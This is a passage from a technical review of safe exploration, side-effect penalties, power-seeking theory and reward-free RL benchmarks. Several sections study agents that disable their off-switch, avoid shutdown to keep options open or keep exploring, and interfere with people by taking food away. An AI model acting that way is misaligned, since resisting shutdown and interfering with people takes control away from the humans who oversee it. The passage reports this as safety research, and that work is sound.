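If some accidents are unavoidable, a designer can have them happen in a simulator or a laboratory. In *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration*, Yang, Simão and colleagues (2023) train an agent, called the guide, in such a setting before the task is known. The guide observes safety costs but no task reward. It receives an artificial reward for the distance it moves at each step and a bonus for varied actions, and it learns to keep its expected cost below a limit. It may exceed the limit as often as necessary while learning.

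Once the task is known, a second agent, the student, learns it in the real environment. The student controls the robot at the start of each episode. As soon as something unsafe happens, the guide takes over until the episode ends. The student also earns extra reward for acting as the guide would, and this extra reward counts for more when the student's policy is unsafe.

Yang and colleagues tested the method on three simulated navigation tasks, ten times each. In the easiest task, a simple robot had to avoid one hazard in a fixed position. In the next, a car had to avoid four hazards and four vases, and its goal moved between episodes. In the hardest task, eight hazards, a vase and the goal all changed position between episodes.

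Only the guide-and-student method and EGPO, which relied on an expert already trained on the task, stayed within the safety limit throughout training. Two standard algorithms that learned from scratch broke the limit early, and in the hardest task they never became safe. Pretraining them with the artificial reward did not solve this and sometimes made it worse, apparently because they adapted poorly to the new reward.

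The takeover rule also mattered. The student broke the limit early in training when it acted alone, and moving control gradually from the guide to the student was also unsafe. When the guide collected all the data, training was safe, but the student did not learn a safe optimal policy.

A second guide, trained without the reward for movement, was just as safe as the first but explored less widely, and its students needed more interactions to find good policies. This is evidence that task-agnostic exploration can help with an unknown task without making the later learning less safe.

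Yang and colleagues do not count the guide's own accidents and training steps in this result, because these happen in a controlled environment. The result also depends on the simulator matching the real environment in everything that affects safety. If the real floor is more slippery than the simulated one, the guide may no longer act safely. Because the limit applies to whole episodes, "safe" again allows a few unsafe actions.

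### Weaker assumptions

*Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent with several fixed objectives, such as speed and energy use, whose relative importance is unknown until after exploration. This setting is narrower than reward-free exploration because the agent observes rewards for each objective as it explores. But the agent estimates the cost function from observations, so the designer needs to know less in advance than in earlier work.

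At the start of each episode, the agent chooses at random between the baseline policy and a more exploratory one. The less certain it is that the exploratory policy is safe, the more often it uses the baseline. What it can guarantee depends on what the designer provides:

| What the designer provides | Violations during learning |
|---|---|
| A safe baseline policy and its expected costs | None, with high probability |
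| A safe baseline policy only | None, with high probability |
| Neither | A limited total, which does not grow with the number of episodes |

In the middle case, the agent first runs the baseline until it has a cautious estimate of the baseline's costs. The number of episodes again rises steeply as those costs get closer to the limit. In the bound, halving the gap multiplies the number of episodes by 16.

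*ActSafe* (2024) also looks for the greatest uncertainty within a set of safe policies. *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (2025) extends guarantees for each episode to linear function approximation but still requires a strictly safe policy. In *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), the reward comes from human feedback, and with high probability every exploration policy keeps a minimum distance from every limit.

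According to *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025), guarantees of zero violation that rely on a safe fallback generally assume that the fallback satisfies the constraint by a known margin and that the violation at any single step is bounded. The second assumption is a poor fit for a catastrophe that no amount of safe behaviour could make up for.

### Harms outside the cost function

A constraint can prevent harms that the designer has listed, even when the task is unknown. SWEET limits the probability that the robot falls, even though what it will later deliver is unknown, and the Mars rover stayed out of the crater without a set destination. The designer has to write a cost function instead of a reward, which is often easier because "do not hit anyone" is simpler to specify than good driving. But designers who use reward-free exploration because they cannot specify what they want may also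 struggle to list every harm to avoid.

Suppose the cost function covers the stairs but not the trays of samples that a laboratory leaves on the floor of the west wing. SWEET treats a room full of samples like any other permitted room with high uncertainty, so the robot will keep going back until its uncertainty is low. If each of 60 permitted rooms has a 1% chance of containing something fragile that nobody listed, a robot that explores them all will enter 0.6 such rooms on average, and one whose task needs only 6 rooms will enter 0.06. Task-directed exploration therefore still has an advantage under the constraint, because the robot stays out of rooms it doesn't need, whether or not anyone foresaw the harm.

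This protection disappears if the trays are in the corridor to the east wing. The task-directed robot has to go that way, and if its reward doesn't depend on the samples, it has no incentive to slow down. A designer can combine the two kinds of protection, as Prajapat and colleagues do by having their robot explore only as needed for its goal and only within a safety constraint.

A mentor can protect against some harms that nobody has listed. A caretaker can steer the robot around the trays without having assigned them a penalty. Cohen and colleagues add that a mentor may avoid some very dangerous sequences of actions because they are complicated and unfamiliar, without recognising the danger. This protection lasts only while the mentor is choosing the actions.

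## Theory and grid-world tests of agents that value possible future tasks

A robot can prepare for unknown tasks by learning about its building and by not breaking or blocking things that a later task might need. The reward-free algorithms described so far only learn. They assume that the building is restored before every episode, so nothing the robot did earlier can rule out a later task.

Suppose the robot could settle in any of five rooms, and a later task gives each room a random reward between 0 and 1. A robot that picks a room at random gets 1/2 on average. If it knows the way to three rooms, it can go to the best of them and averages 3/4, and if it knows the way to all five, it averages 5/6. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) uses a similar example to show that an agent gains power by learning about its environment. But if the robot finds all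 five rooms and then jams the doors of two, its average falls back to 3/4, as if it had never found those two.

An agent rewarded for being ready for future tasks can have a reason to explore and a reason to keep its options open. The two can conflict, because a robot may have to drop a vase to find out whether it breaks. How much each reason counts depends on how the designer measures readiness. If the measure is what the agent could achieve with its present knowledge, learning more and having more options both raise it. If the measure is what a perfectly informed agent could achieve from the same state, only having more options raises it.

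### A reward for future tasks

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, chose the measure that assumes perfect information. They wanted a way to stop agents from doing needless damage without listing every kind of damage in advance. They reason that side effects matter because someone may later want another task done in the same environment, which is not reset between tasks.

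The agent therefore receives an extra reward on top of the reward for its current task. In state s, this extra reward is

β × D(s) × sum over future tasks i of F(i) V_i(s).

Here F(i) is the probability of task i, V_i(s) is the best expected return on that task starting from s, and β sets how much future tasks count. Each future task is to reach one particular state, and all states are equally likely to be the goal. V_i(s) is γⁿ if the shortest route to the goal takes n steps, where γ is a discount factor slightly below 1, and zero if the goal can't be reached. D(s) is 1 when the current task has ended and 1 − γ before that, because 1 − γ is the assumed chance that the current task ends at any given step.

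Suppose a vase stands on the robot's shortest path. A state describes the whole room, so the vase is intact in half of the possible goals. If the average future value is 0.8 while the vase is intact, breaking it lowers the average to about 0.4. With γ = 0.99, a two-step detour lowers the robot's reward by only about 2%. Unless β is very small, the robot will go around the vase, even though nobody told it to protect the vase.

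An older method rewards the agent for being able to return to its starting state. This is a future-task reward with only one possible task, and it fails when the current task can't be undone. For example, a robot that breaks eggs to make an omelette can never return to its starting state, so it loses no further reward if it then sets the kitchen on fire. If the reward covered many possible future tasks, the fire would still lower it.

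### Why the agent takes the food away

The same reward can make an agent interfere with people. For example, a robot could take away a meal that someone is about to eat, because eating it would make every future task involving that food impossible.

Krakovna and colleagues define interference by comparison with a default policy, usually doing nothing, which represents what would happen if the agent did not act on its own account. An agent interferes if it departs from this policy for a purpose other than its current task. It has an incentive to interfere if, when the task's reward is set to zero, some policy collects more of the extra reward than the default policy does.

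Their simplest example has two states. Let x₀ be the state in which the food is on the table and x₁ the state in which the person has eaten it. The default policy moves from x₀ to x₁, and there is no way back. The agent can also choose to stay in x₀. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9 and the two states are equally likely to be the goal of the future task:

| Goal of the future task | Value at x₀ | Value at x₁ |
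|---|---|---|
| x₀ (food on the table) | 1 | 0 |
| x₁ (food eaten) | 0.9 | 1 |
| Average | 0.95 | 0.5 |

The agent does better by staying in x₀. With β = 1, it collects a total of 0.95 if it resists the default forever and 0.545 if it lets the person eat.

Making the food less likely to be needed does little to remove this incentive. In general, the agent interferes whenever F(0) > (1 − γ) F(1), where F(0) is the probability that the future task needs the food and F(1) is the probability of the other goal. At γ = 0.9, the agent takes the food if the chance of needing it is above 1 in 11. At γ = 0.99, the threshold falls to 1 in 101, because the agent gives more weight to the distant future.

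The remedy is to ignore future tasks that would have been impossible anyway. While the agent works, the algorithm keeps track of a reference agent that has followed the default policy from the start. For each possible future task, it then imagines both agents heading for the goal, and it pays the reward only when both have arrived. In an environment without chance, the value of task i becomes

min(V_i(agent's state), V_i(reference agent's state)).

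After one step, the reference agent is in x₁:

| Goal of the future task | Agent stayed in x₀ | Agent moved to x₁ |
|---|---|---|
| x₀ (food on the table) | min(1, 0) = 0 | min(0, 0) = 0 |
| x₁ (food eaten) | min(0.9, 1) = 0.9 | min(1, 1) = 1 |
| Average | 0.45 | 0.5 |

The agent now slightly prefers to let the person eat. The general proof is that the minimum cannot exceed the value from the reference agent's state, and the default policy reaches that value at every step, so no other policy can collect more.

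### Results in the grid worlds

Krakovna and colleagues tested the method in small grid worlds, where the agent can move in four directions or stay put:

- In Sushi, a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry person. The agent interferes if it takes the dish off the belt.
- In Vase, the shortest path to the goal runs through a vase.
- In Box, a box blocks the way. The shortest path pushes it into a corner for good, while a slightly longer one leaves it movable.
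- In Soko-coin, the agent collects two or three coins with as many boxes in the way. It can save time by pushing boxes into places from which it can't retrieve them.

They compared agents with no extra reward, with a reward for reversibility, and with the future-task reward with and without the default policy as a filter. Exact versions calculated a separate value for every goal. Approximate versions used a small neural network that estimates the value of any goal from any state. The table gives the average number of interferences per episode in Sushi and of side effects elsewhere:

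| Extra reward | Sushi | Vase | Box | Soko-coin, 2 boxes | Soko-coin, 3 boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Reversibility | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, unfiltered, exact | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | out of memory |
| Future tasks, filtered, exact | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | out of memory |
| Future tasks, unfiltered, approximate | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |
| Future tasks, filtered, approximate | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

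The exact results match the theory. The unfiltered agent took the sushi in every episode, while an agent with no extra reward left it alone, so the reward for future tasks caused the problem. The filter fixed this without causing more side effects. The approximate agents are more relevant to larger environments but were much less reliable. With three boxes, they still spoiled about one box per episode.

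These figures come from the last 1,000 episodes, when the agents had stopped exploring. They show that the final policies avoid damage, but the agents may have broken vases during training. Training took at least 50,000 episodes, in which the agents had to learn which actions close off future tasks. Krakovna and colleagues treat safe exploration as a separate problem and suggest combining their method with others that address it.

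### Choosing the default policy

The proof covers only deterministic environments. Suppose a person walks into the room and, one time in ten, knocks over a vase. The algorithm simulates the reference agent separately, so the simulated vase may survive when the real one doesn't. If the agent does nothing, both vases survive with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. If it blocks the person's way, the real vase always survives and the probability rises to 0.9. Ignoring discounting, the agent therefore gains by interfering, even with the filter.

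To prevent this, both agents would have to face the same random events, so that the person knocks over either both vases or neither. A simulator can arrange this by reusing its random numbers, but Krakovna and colleagues do not know how to do it in a real environment.

They also leave open the choice of default policy. "Doing nothing" is clear in a grid world, but it could mean several things for a robot halfway down a staircase or holding a door for someone. The default does not have to be safe or useful, because it is only used to identify outcomes that the agent did not cause.

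Even with a fixed default, the designer has to decide when the comparison starts. Suppose the robot opens the front door to go to the shop, and the wind will break a vase unless the robot closes the door behind it. If the comparison starts at the beginning of the episode, the reference agent has left the door shut and the vase is intact, so the robot has a reason to close the door. If the comparison restarts at every step, the broken vase becomes the default as soon as the door is open, and closing the door earns nothing.

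Starting from the beginning can lead the robot to undo its own work. For example, a robot whose task is to rescue a vase from a conveyor belt may collect its reward and then put the vase back on the belt, because the vase would have broken under the default policy. Krakovna and colleagues suggest rewarding the robot for as long as the vase is safe, so that it would lose reward by putting the vase back.

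### Penalties for lost and gained options

The future-task reward grew out of two earlier penalties. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, penalise the agent for making states harder to reach than they would have been by default. If R(x, y) is γ to the power of the number of steps from x to y, the penalty is

average over states y of max(R(default state, y) − R(agent's state, y), 0).

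In the two-state example, staying in x₀ incurs a penalty of 0.05, which is the difference between 0.5 and 0.45 in the filtered table. In deterministic environments, the filtered future-task reward always gives the same incentives as this penalty.

Attainable utility preservation replaces states with a set of auxiliary reward functions. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, define the penalty for action a in state s as

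sum over auxiliary rewards i of |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, do nothing)|,

where Q_i is the best return the agent could get on reward i after that action. They drew the auxiliary rewards at random, and in one grid world five of them were enough to prevent side effects. Apparently, most actions that spoil one goal also spoil many others. In the larger game environment of *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020), a single random reward was enough to avoid many side effects.

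The vertical bars mean that the agent is penalized for gaining ability as well as for losing it. Penalizing gains is meant to discourage the agent from avoiding shutdown. An agent that has been switched off can't achieve anything, so avoiding shutdown greatly increases what it can achieve. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli tested this in a grid world where the agent could reach its goal only by disabling its off-switch. Their agent left the switch alone when it looked nine steps ahead, but disabled it when it looked only one step ahead or when the penalty covered only losses. An agent with the relative reachability penalty also disabled the switch.

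The filtered future-task reward should fail this test too, since it gives the same incentives as relative reachability in deterministic environments. The filter removes the reward for escaping shutdown to stay ready for later tasks, but it does not stop the agent from escaping to finish its current task.

Penalising gains leaves some problems unsolved. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) lists three limitations of the original method: it has to compute the best return for every auxiliary reward, gives no principled way to set the strength of the penalty, and does not guarantee how often the agent will cause harm. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Alex Turner said that the method does not address whether training gives an agent the goal its designers intended.

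### Preserving other people's options

These methods all measure what the agent itself can do, as *Be Considerate* (2021) points out. Suppose a robot stores the building's only stepladder on a shelf that it alone can reach. The robot can still do every task that needs the ladder, so it receives little or no penalty, but nobody else can use the ladder. *Be Considerate* proposes that the agent also take into account how its actions affect what other agents can do in the future.

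Much of the recent work uses empowerment, which is the maximum mutual information between an agent's actions and the states that follow. In a deterministic world, it is the logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach. An agent that maximises its own empowerment has a strong reason to avoid shutdown, because its actions would have no effect afterwards and its empowerment would be zero. *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025) adds that such an agent should avoid any course of action likely to reduce its options later. Krakovna and colleagues expect such an agent to interfere with others for the same reason.

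An assistant can instead prepare for whatever a person decides to do by maximising that person's empowerment. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) applies this to language models that help people write code. The assistant learns to write only the parts that are easy to predict and to leave the design decisions to the person, so it never has to guess what the person is trying to build.

Counting options becomes harder when several people are involved. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) concerns assistants that increase one person's options while reducing another's. For example, giving one person the only key to a shared room increases that person's options and reduces everyone else's. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) proposes a single objective that combines different people's empowerment according to stated principles of fairness. The aim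 is for agents pursuing this objective to accept correction and follow social norms without separate rules for either.

### When ordinary tasks favour open options

An agent may keep its options open even if nobody rewards it for doing so. Turner, Smith and colleagues define the power of a state as

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average over rewards R of [V_R(s) − R(s)],

where V_R(s) is the best discounted return from s under reward R. This is close to the unfiltered future-task reward, but the tasks can be any reward functions, and the agent gets no credit for its present state. If each state's reward is random between 0 and 1, a robot that someone has switched off for good has a POWER of 1/2. A robot that can settle in either of two rooms has a POWER of 2/3.

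They then prove that, under certain conditions, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open. "Most" here means most of the ways to assign the same set of reward values to states. Suppose the robot can settle in any of 100 states, one of which is being switched off. For any reward function with a single highest value, being switched off is the best long-run outcome in only 1 in 100 of the possible assignments of its values to those states.

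The theorems assume a finite environment that the agent observes fully, and they apply only to optimal policies. They also require a kind of symmetry, in which the larger set of options contains a relabelled copy of the smaller one. Even then, gaining POWER is not always optimal. In one example, one action leads towards three possible end points, while another leads more directly to two of them. The first action leads to a POWER of 3/4 and the second to 2/3, but the first is optimal for only a third of random rewards.

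Turner and Tadepalli later dropped the assumptions of optimality and full observability in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*. They require only that changing a parameter, such as the reward, can redirect the agent's choices towards different outcomes. On the website turntrout, Turner now calls the focus on optimal policies misleading for alignment work.

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) objects that counting the ways values could be arranged tells us little about any particular agent. Suppose someone values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two values would produce a robber, but that does not show that this person could easily have become one. An agent's values come from its training, which does not shuffle them at random.

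The grid-world results support this objection. Turner, Smith and colleagues suggest that optimal policies tend to avoid breaking a vase, because breaking it reduces the available options. Yet the agent with no extra reward broke the vase in every episode. It was rewarded for reaching a place, whether or not the vase was intact. The theorem allows such exceptions, but rewards of this kind are common in practice.

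Thorstad also argues that the result depends on how the designer represents shutdown. If we replace the single "off" state with a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, the same theorem implies that most agents will prefer to enter it. Either designers can remove the danger by offering such a network, or a sensible agent would see all its states as equivalent, and counting states was the wrong method. Thorstad also notes that preferring to keep options open is much weaker than seeking enough power to disempower humanity.

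Part of the reply is to count only goals that training could have produced. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) considers only reward functions that fit the agent's behaviour in training, and finds that incentives to seek power are still likely. But it assumes that training picks one of these functions at random, which is close to what Thorstad disputes. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) takes a middle position, arguing that power is useful for a wide range of goals but that we often can't rank an agent's options by power without knowing its goals. It finds the prediction of power-seeking more informative for an agent that could gain almost absolute power.

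Objections about random goals matter less for an agent rewarded for being ready for future tasks, because its designer included the value of keeping options open in that reward. In the unfiltered two-state example, the agent will resist the default, but how far it would go depends on β, the likely tasks and what it would lose by resisting.

### Agents that only collect data

The reward-free algorithms described earlier give the agent a bonus for visiting unfamiliar states, and this bonus does not depend on what the agent will be able to do later. In the two-state example, such an agent would stay in x₀ only until it had learned enough about that state, then move to x₁, which would now be less familiar. It might delay the person's meal, but it would have no lasting reason to prevent it.

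It also has no reason to protect the vase. A room with a broken vase is one more state it has to cover, like the foot of the stairs. Without resets, the robot could end up with an accurate model of a building in which many tasks are no longer possible.

A data-collecting agent can still have a temporary reason to avoid shutdown. Turner, Smith and colleagues mention that in Atari games, staying alive helps an agent satisfy its curiosity as well as finish the game. A robot switched off halfway through an episode can't visit any more unfamiliar places in that episode, so an algorithm that plans ahead will favour routes on which the robot keeps running. This incentive weakens as the building becomes familiar. It would be stronger without resets, because shutdown would then end all exploration.

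Once the robot has a task, whether it keeps its options open or resists being switched off depends on that task's reward and not on how it collected the data.

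## Benchmark experiments with policies pretrained without reward

Little in the theorems applies to the large neural networks that control most simulated robots, so researchers run experiments to test how well pretraining prepares these networks for an unknown task. They pretrain a network on a signal that the agent generates itself, then reveal a task and fine-tune the network on that task's reward. Some methods pretrain on a stored log, as *Occupancy Modeling via Drifting* (2026) does, but in the experiments below the agent gathers its own experience.

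### Rewards the agent generates itself

During pretraining, the agent calculates a bonus after every step and learns to collect as much of it as it can. Many methods reward surprise. In the Intrinsic Curiosity Module (ICM), the agent trains a model to predict what its actions will do, and the bonus is the model's error:

bonus = |predicted next state − actual next state|².

A delivery robot rewarded for prediction error would get a large bonus in a wing it had never entered and a small one in its usual corridor. The bonus would also stay large in front of a television showing static, however long the robot watched, because static is unpredictable. The Disagreement method avoids this by training several models and using the variance of their predictions as the bonus. After enough static, all the models predict its average, so the bonus disappears. In Random Network Distillation (RND), the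 agent predicts the output of a network with fixed random weights, which it does badly for unfamiliar states.

State-entropy methods adapt maximum-entropy exploration to robots that almost never return to exactly the same state and so can't count visits. In Active Pre-Training (APT), the robot measures how far it is from the nearest states in a sample of its log:

bonus = sum over the k nearest logged states z of log |s − z|.

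In skill discovery, the policy receives a skill number w as an extra input, and another network, q, guesses that number from the state. The bonus is high when q gives the correct skill a high probability:

bonus = log q(w given s) + a constant.

DIAYN, the method from *Diversity is All You Need*, uses this bonus to learn the kind of distinguishable skills that the minimax theorem describes.

Empowerment, which measures how much an agent's actions can affect what happens next, can also serve as a bonus. A robot would then receive a larger bonus in a hallway with five exits than in a cupboard with one.

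### The 2021 benchmark

Researchers originally tested these bonuses with different learning algorithms and on different tasks, which made the results hard to compare. *URLB*, the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark (Laskin, Yarats and colleagues, 2021), tested eight methods with the same learning algorithm and changed only the bonus. A simulated two-legged walker had to stand, walk, run and flip, a four-legged robot had to stand, walk, run and jump, and an arm with a gripper had to reach four different targets.

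The procedure was:

1. Pretrain the agent for 2 million steps without the task's reward.
2. Copy its networks, empty its log and fine-tune for 100,000 steps on one task.
3. Return to the pretrained copy and do the same for each of the body's other tasks.
4. Divide each score by that of an agent trained on the task alone for 2 million steps.

Laskin and colleagues would have called the benchmark solved if the fine-tuned agents had come close to 100%. The best methods reached 40–70%.

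Training from scratch for the same 100,000 steps was sometimes just as good. The table gives the quadruped's average score over its four tasks, out of a maximum of 1,000, when the agent received exact measurements of its body:

| Bonus | 100,000 pretraining steps | 2 million pretraining steps |
|---|---|---|
| None (training from scratch) | 254 | 254 |
| ICM | 265 | 203 |
| Disagreement | 286 | 673 |
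| RND | 315 | 671 |
| APT | 307 | 464 |

After 2 million steps, Disagreement and RND scored about 2.6 times as high as training from scratch, while ICM scored lower than training from scratch. The walker gained much less from pretraining. On its walking task, RND scored 828, compared with 748 for training from scratch.

Laskin and colleagues grouped the results by bonus family, body and input type. In 9 of the 18 combinations, performance stayed flat or fell as pretraining grew longer, which they considered potentially the biggest drawback of the methods.

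Skill discovery methods did worst overall. On three of the arm's four tasks, DIAYN scored between 11 and 31 after 2 million pretraining steps, while training from scratch scored between 94 and 117. These methods probably did badly because they learn only a small set of skills. Episodes in the benchmark have a fixed length, so they continue after a robot falls over, and the easiest skills to tell apart may be different ways of lying on the ground. This problem was less visible in some older simulators because they ended the episode when the robot fell, which gave the agent indirect information that later tasks would require it to stay upright.

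### Scores since 2021

Part of the later improvement came from using a smaller network rather than from better exploration. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Augmenting Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning with Self-Reference*, ran ten methods on the benchmark with an internal layer of 256 units instead of 1,024, which alone raised the average over the middle half of the runs by 25%. They then let the agent look up similar moments from its own past while acting. RND with this addition reached 86% of the score of an agent trained on each task for 2 million steps.

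The Exploratory Diffusion Model (ExDM), from Ying, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Exploratory Diffusion Model for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, uses a newer kind of bonus. A diffusion model learns to remove random noise from examples, which here are the states in the agent's log. The bonus is its error in estimating the noise:

bonus = average over noise samples of |estimated noise − actual noise|².

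The error tends to be large for states unlike those in the log, so the agent seeks out such states. Generating each action with a diffusion model would be slow, so a simpler policy chooses the actions during exploration.

In the largest of seven mazes, ExDM covered 71% of the area in 100,000 steps. The best of twelve earlier methods covered 59%, and RND covered 33%. Ying and colleagues also tested ExDM on 16 tasks, the original 12 plus four for a one-legged hopper, using the benchmark's usual numbers of steps. It averaged 77% of the score of an agent trained on each task for 2 million steps, compared with 67% for the next-best method, 59% for RND and 29% for DIAYN. Its performance kept improving as pretraining increased from 100,000 to 2 million steps. In a harder version of the benchmark, where the robot's body varied, ExDM again averaged 77%, compared with 68% for the next-best method.

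The lead over older methods is less certain than these numbers suggest, because the older methods score very differently in different papers. The table gives average scores over four tasks:

| Method and source | Walker | Quadruped | Arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement, run by Ying and colleagues | 456 | 433 | 131 |
| Disagreement, run by Zhao and colleagues | 739 | 789 | 152 |
| ExDM, run by Ying and colleagues | 685 | 778 | 179 |

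With the smaller network, a method from 2019 matches or beats ExDM on the walker and the quadruped and does worse only on the arm. The choice of network can matter as much as seven years of work on bonuses, but we can't conclude which bonus is better, because a smaller network might improve ExDM too.

### New goals, rules and maps

In these experiments only the reward changes between pretraining and fine-tuning, apart from the test with varying bodies. Pappalardo (2026), in *Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration*, pretrains an agent to explore and adapt in environments it has not seen. The method is called ULEE, and each round of training works like this:

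1. A goal-search policy explores a new environment and collects candidate goals. It earns more for reaching goals that a separate network predicts will be hard for the main agent.
2. The algorithm picks a candidate at random from those with a predicted failure rate between 10% and 90%.
3. The main agent plays several episodes in that environment. Nobody tells it the goal, but it receives a reward when it reaches it and remembers earlier episodes.
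4. The algorithm records the agent's success in the last few episodes and uses it to improve the predictions of difficulty.

Difficulty depends only on the last few episodes, so a goal that the agent fails at first but learns to reach counts as easy. Training can then concentrate on goals that remain difficult after practice.

The tests used grid worlds with four or six rooms, in which the agent sees only a 5 × 5 patch. Rules determine what happens when objects meet, and the agent may have to trigger some of them before it can reach the goal. Pappalardo set aside 100,000 combinations of goals, rules and starting objects for testing. Within 20 episodes, the pretrained agent reached more than twice as many of these goals as random movement or DIAYN did. Over 30 episodes, its average return rose up to threefold with no change to the network's weights. Still, in two of the three test settings,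 it received no reward on 60% of tasks.

The agent also transferred to new maps. After 20 episodes of practice, it scored 0.75 on a task that involves unlocking a door, compared with 0.03 for random movement. In a 16 × 16 room with a locked door and a key, it scored only 0.11, and random movement scored zero.

These results depend on how the designer defines a goal during pretraining. ULEE did best when a goal was a particular count of each kind of object in the grid. When a goal was an exact arrangement of the grid, including the agent's position, the score on the unlocking task fell from 0.75 to 0.02. The exact arrangement worked better, though, in large empty rooms, where the agent only has to reach a location. Pretraining without a task's reward can therefore still build in a strong assumption about later tasks.

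### Exploring well and ending with a useful policy

An agent may visit every room during pretraining and still end up with a policy that stays in one. Its exploration bonus for a familiar room shrinks, so it moves on and may forget how to get back. In *Reward-free Pretraining for Reinforcement Learning via Occupancy Coverage Maximization*, Pratticò, Novelli and colleagues (2026) found this with several standard bonuses in a small grid world where narrow corridors connect a central room to others. The agents' logs were varied, but at any one time their policies often concentrated on a single region.

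Their method, ROVER, trains one policy to spread its own visits. With a finite number of states, it minimises

sum over states s of d(s)²,

where d(s) is the share of time spent in s, with later steps counting for less. This is the probability that two independent draws from d give the same state. It is 0.01 for a robot that divides its time equally among 100 rooms and 1 for a robot that never leaves one.

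ROVER estimates this sum with a learned model of the environment. Because the model has no data about unexplored places, it would predict no penalty for going there without a correction. ROVER therefore sends all such predictions to an imaginary "sink" state with a fixed penalty. The higher the penalty, the closer the agent stays to places it knows. In a test where the model could use only the latest batch of data, the agent without the sink kept forgetting rooms and rediscovering them, while the agent with the sink expanded into new rooms and still covered the old ones. After pretraining, the final policy could cover the whole environment again with about a tenth of the samples the first exploration took.

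Schneider, Krug and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment*, pretrain a single policy to seek places with many options. Empowerment depends on how many steps ahead the agent looks. Over 32 steps, the agent could reach most cells of their grid world from anywhere, so nearly every cell had the same value and the bonus gave little guidance. They therefore add up the empowerment for all horizons and give longer ones less weight:

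discounted empowerment = sum over k from 0 to H of λᵏ × (empowerment over k + 1 steps), with λ = 0.95.

They then fine-tuned the agent to reach each possible goal cell. Pretraining clearly helped REINFORCE, a simple learning algorithm, and helped a more stable actor-critic algorithm less. It did not clearly improve PPO, a widely used modern algorithm, but with DQN, another such algorithm, pretrained agents learned faster and finished with somewhat better scores. They also tried a policy based on the best start in the minimax theorem. It learned faster than an agent without pretraining, but more slowly than the policy that sought empowered cells.

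We can learn little from these results about exploring an unknown building, because Schneider and colleagues calculated the empowerment of every cell before pretraining began. That calculation requires the transition probabilities, and an agent that has them can already plan for any goal. To be useful in practice, the method would have to estimate empowerment from the agent's own experience. Schneider and colleagues leave doing this efficiently at scale to future work.

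### Where the gains come from

A pretrained agent might do better because it starts with useful behaviour, has learned to interpret its inputs, or explores the new task faster. Most benchmark scores combine these effects, but some of the experiments help to separate them.

Pretraining can help through behaviour alone. In one of the ROVER experiments, the agent received a separate label for each state, so it had no images to interpret, and only the policy carried over. An ordinary learner took much longer to find distant goals than near ones, but distance made little difference when the learner started from ROVER's policy. The quadruped's results with exact measurements also suggest that behaviour explains the benefit, since the agent already had a nearly ideal description of its body.

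Learning to interpret inputs matters more when the agent receives camera images instead of exact measurements. In the 2021 benchmark, the walker trained from scratch scored an average of 628 with exact measurements but only 119 with images. Pretraining with Disagreement raised the score with images to 367. The ROVER experiments show a similar effect. With images, one standard learner made no progress towards a goal in the second room until it received both the pretrained policy and the pretrained image-processing layers, though this comparison doesn't separate their contributions.

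The best evidence for faster exploration comes from ULEE, whose agent found more of the hidden goals within 20 episodes with its weights fixed. It had learned a way of searching that also worked under rules it had never seen. ROVER's policy helps in a simpler way, by visiting every region often, so it soon finds a goal that gives no signal from a distance.

Fine-tuning can destroy this advantage. Zhao and colleagues found that after 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on each task, the exploration bonus the quadruped earned with ordinary RND had fallen to between 46% and 74% of its level at the end of pretraining. Some of this loss is unavoidable, because a robot that must stand still has to stop exploring. But an agent that stops exploring before it has found a good solution wastes part of its preparation.

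### How varied the tasks are

The people who design and tune the methods know the benchmark tasks, even though the agent does not. Laskin and colleagues searched for the best-performing settings for each method, and later researchers have worked on the same 12 tasks for five years. Tasks for the same body also have a lot in common. All four walker tasks need balance, and the arm's tasks differ only in where it has to reach. A high score therefore shows that pretraining can prepare an agent for several related movements, but it is weaker evidence that pretraining would help a parcel-delivery robot that may later have to inspect pipes.

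ULEE's tests are broader, since goals, rules and maps all vary. However, the same generator produces the training environments and most of the test environments. The network that selects goals also has access to the full state during pretraining, although the agent observes only a small patch.

All these simulators also restart after each episode, so a walker can fall a thousand times in pretraining without lasting damage. The benchmark scores don't account for the damage such falls could do to a real robot. Laskin and colleagues warn that more capable robots trained this way could harm themselves or their surroundings, and they suggest research on how to explore within broad human preferences.

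### Counting the reward-free steps

URLB treats interaction without reward as unlimited and compares agents only by their performance after the task arrives. This makes sense if simulation takes little compute and people have to supply every reward by hand, or if the agent must perform well soon after the task arrives. On a real robot, though, a step takes as long without a reward as with one. At ten actions a second, 2 million steps take about 56 hours.

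Once these steps are counted, pretraining is less efficient for a single task than training on that task from the start. The pretrained ExDM agent reaches 77% of the reference score on average after 2.1 million total steps, while an agent trained on the task from the start reaches 100% after 2 million.

With more tasks, the agent shares the cost of pretraining among them. Let x be the number of steps that a learner from scratch needs on each task to match the pretrained agent's score. Pretraining breaks even after n tasks, where

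2,000,000 + 100,000 × n = x × n, so that n = 2,000,000/(x − 100,000).

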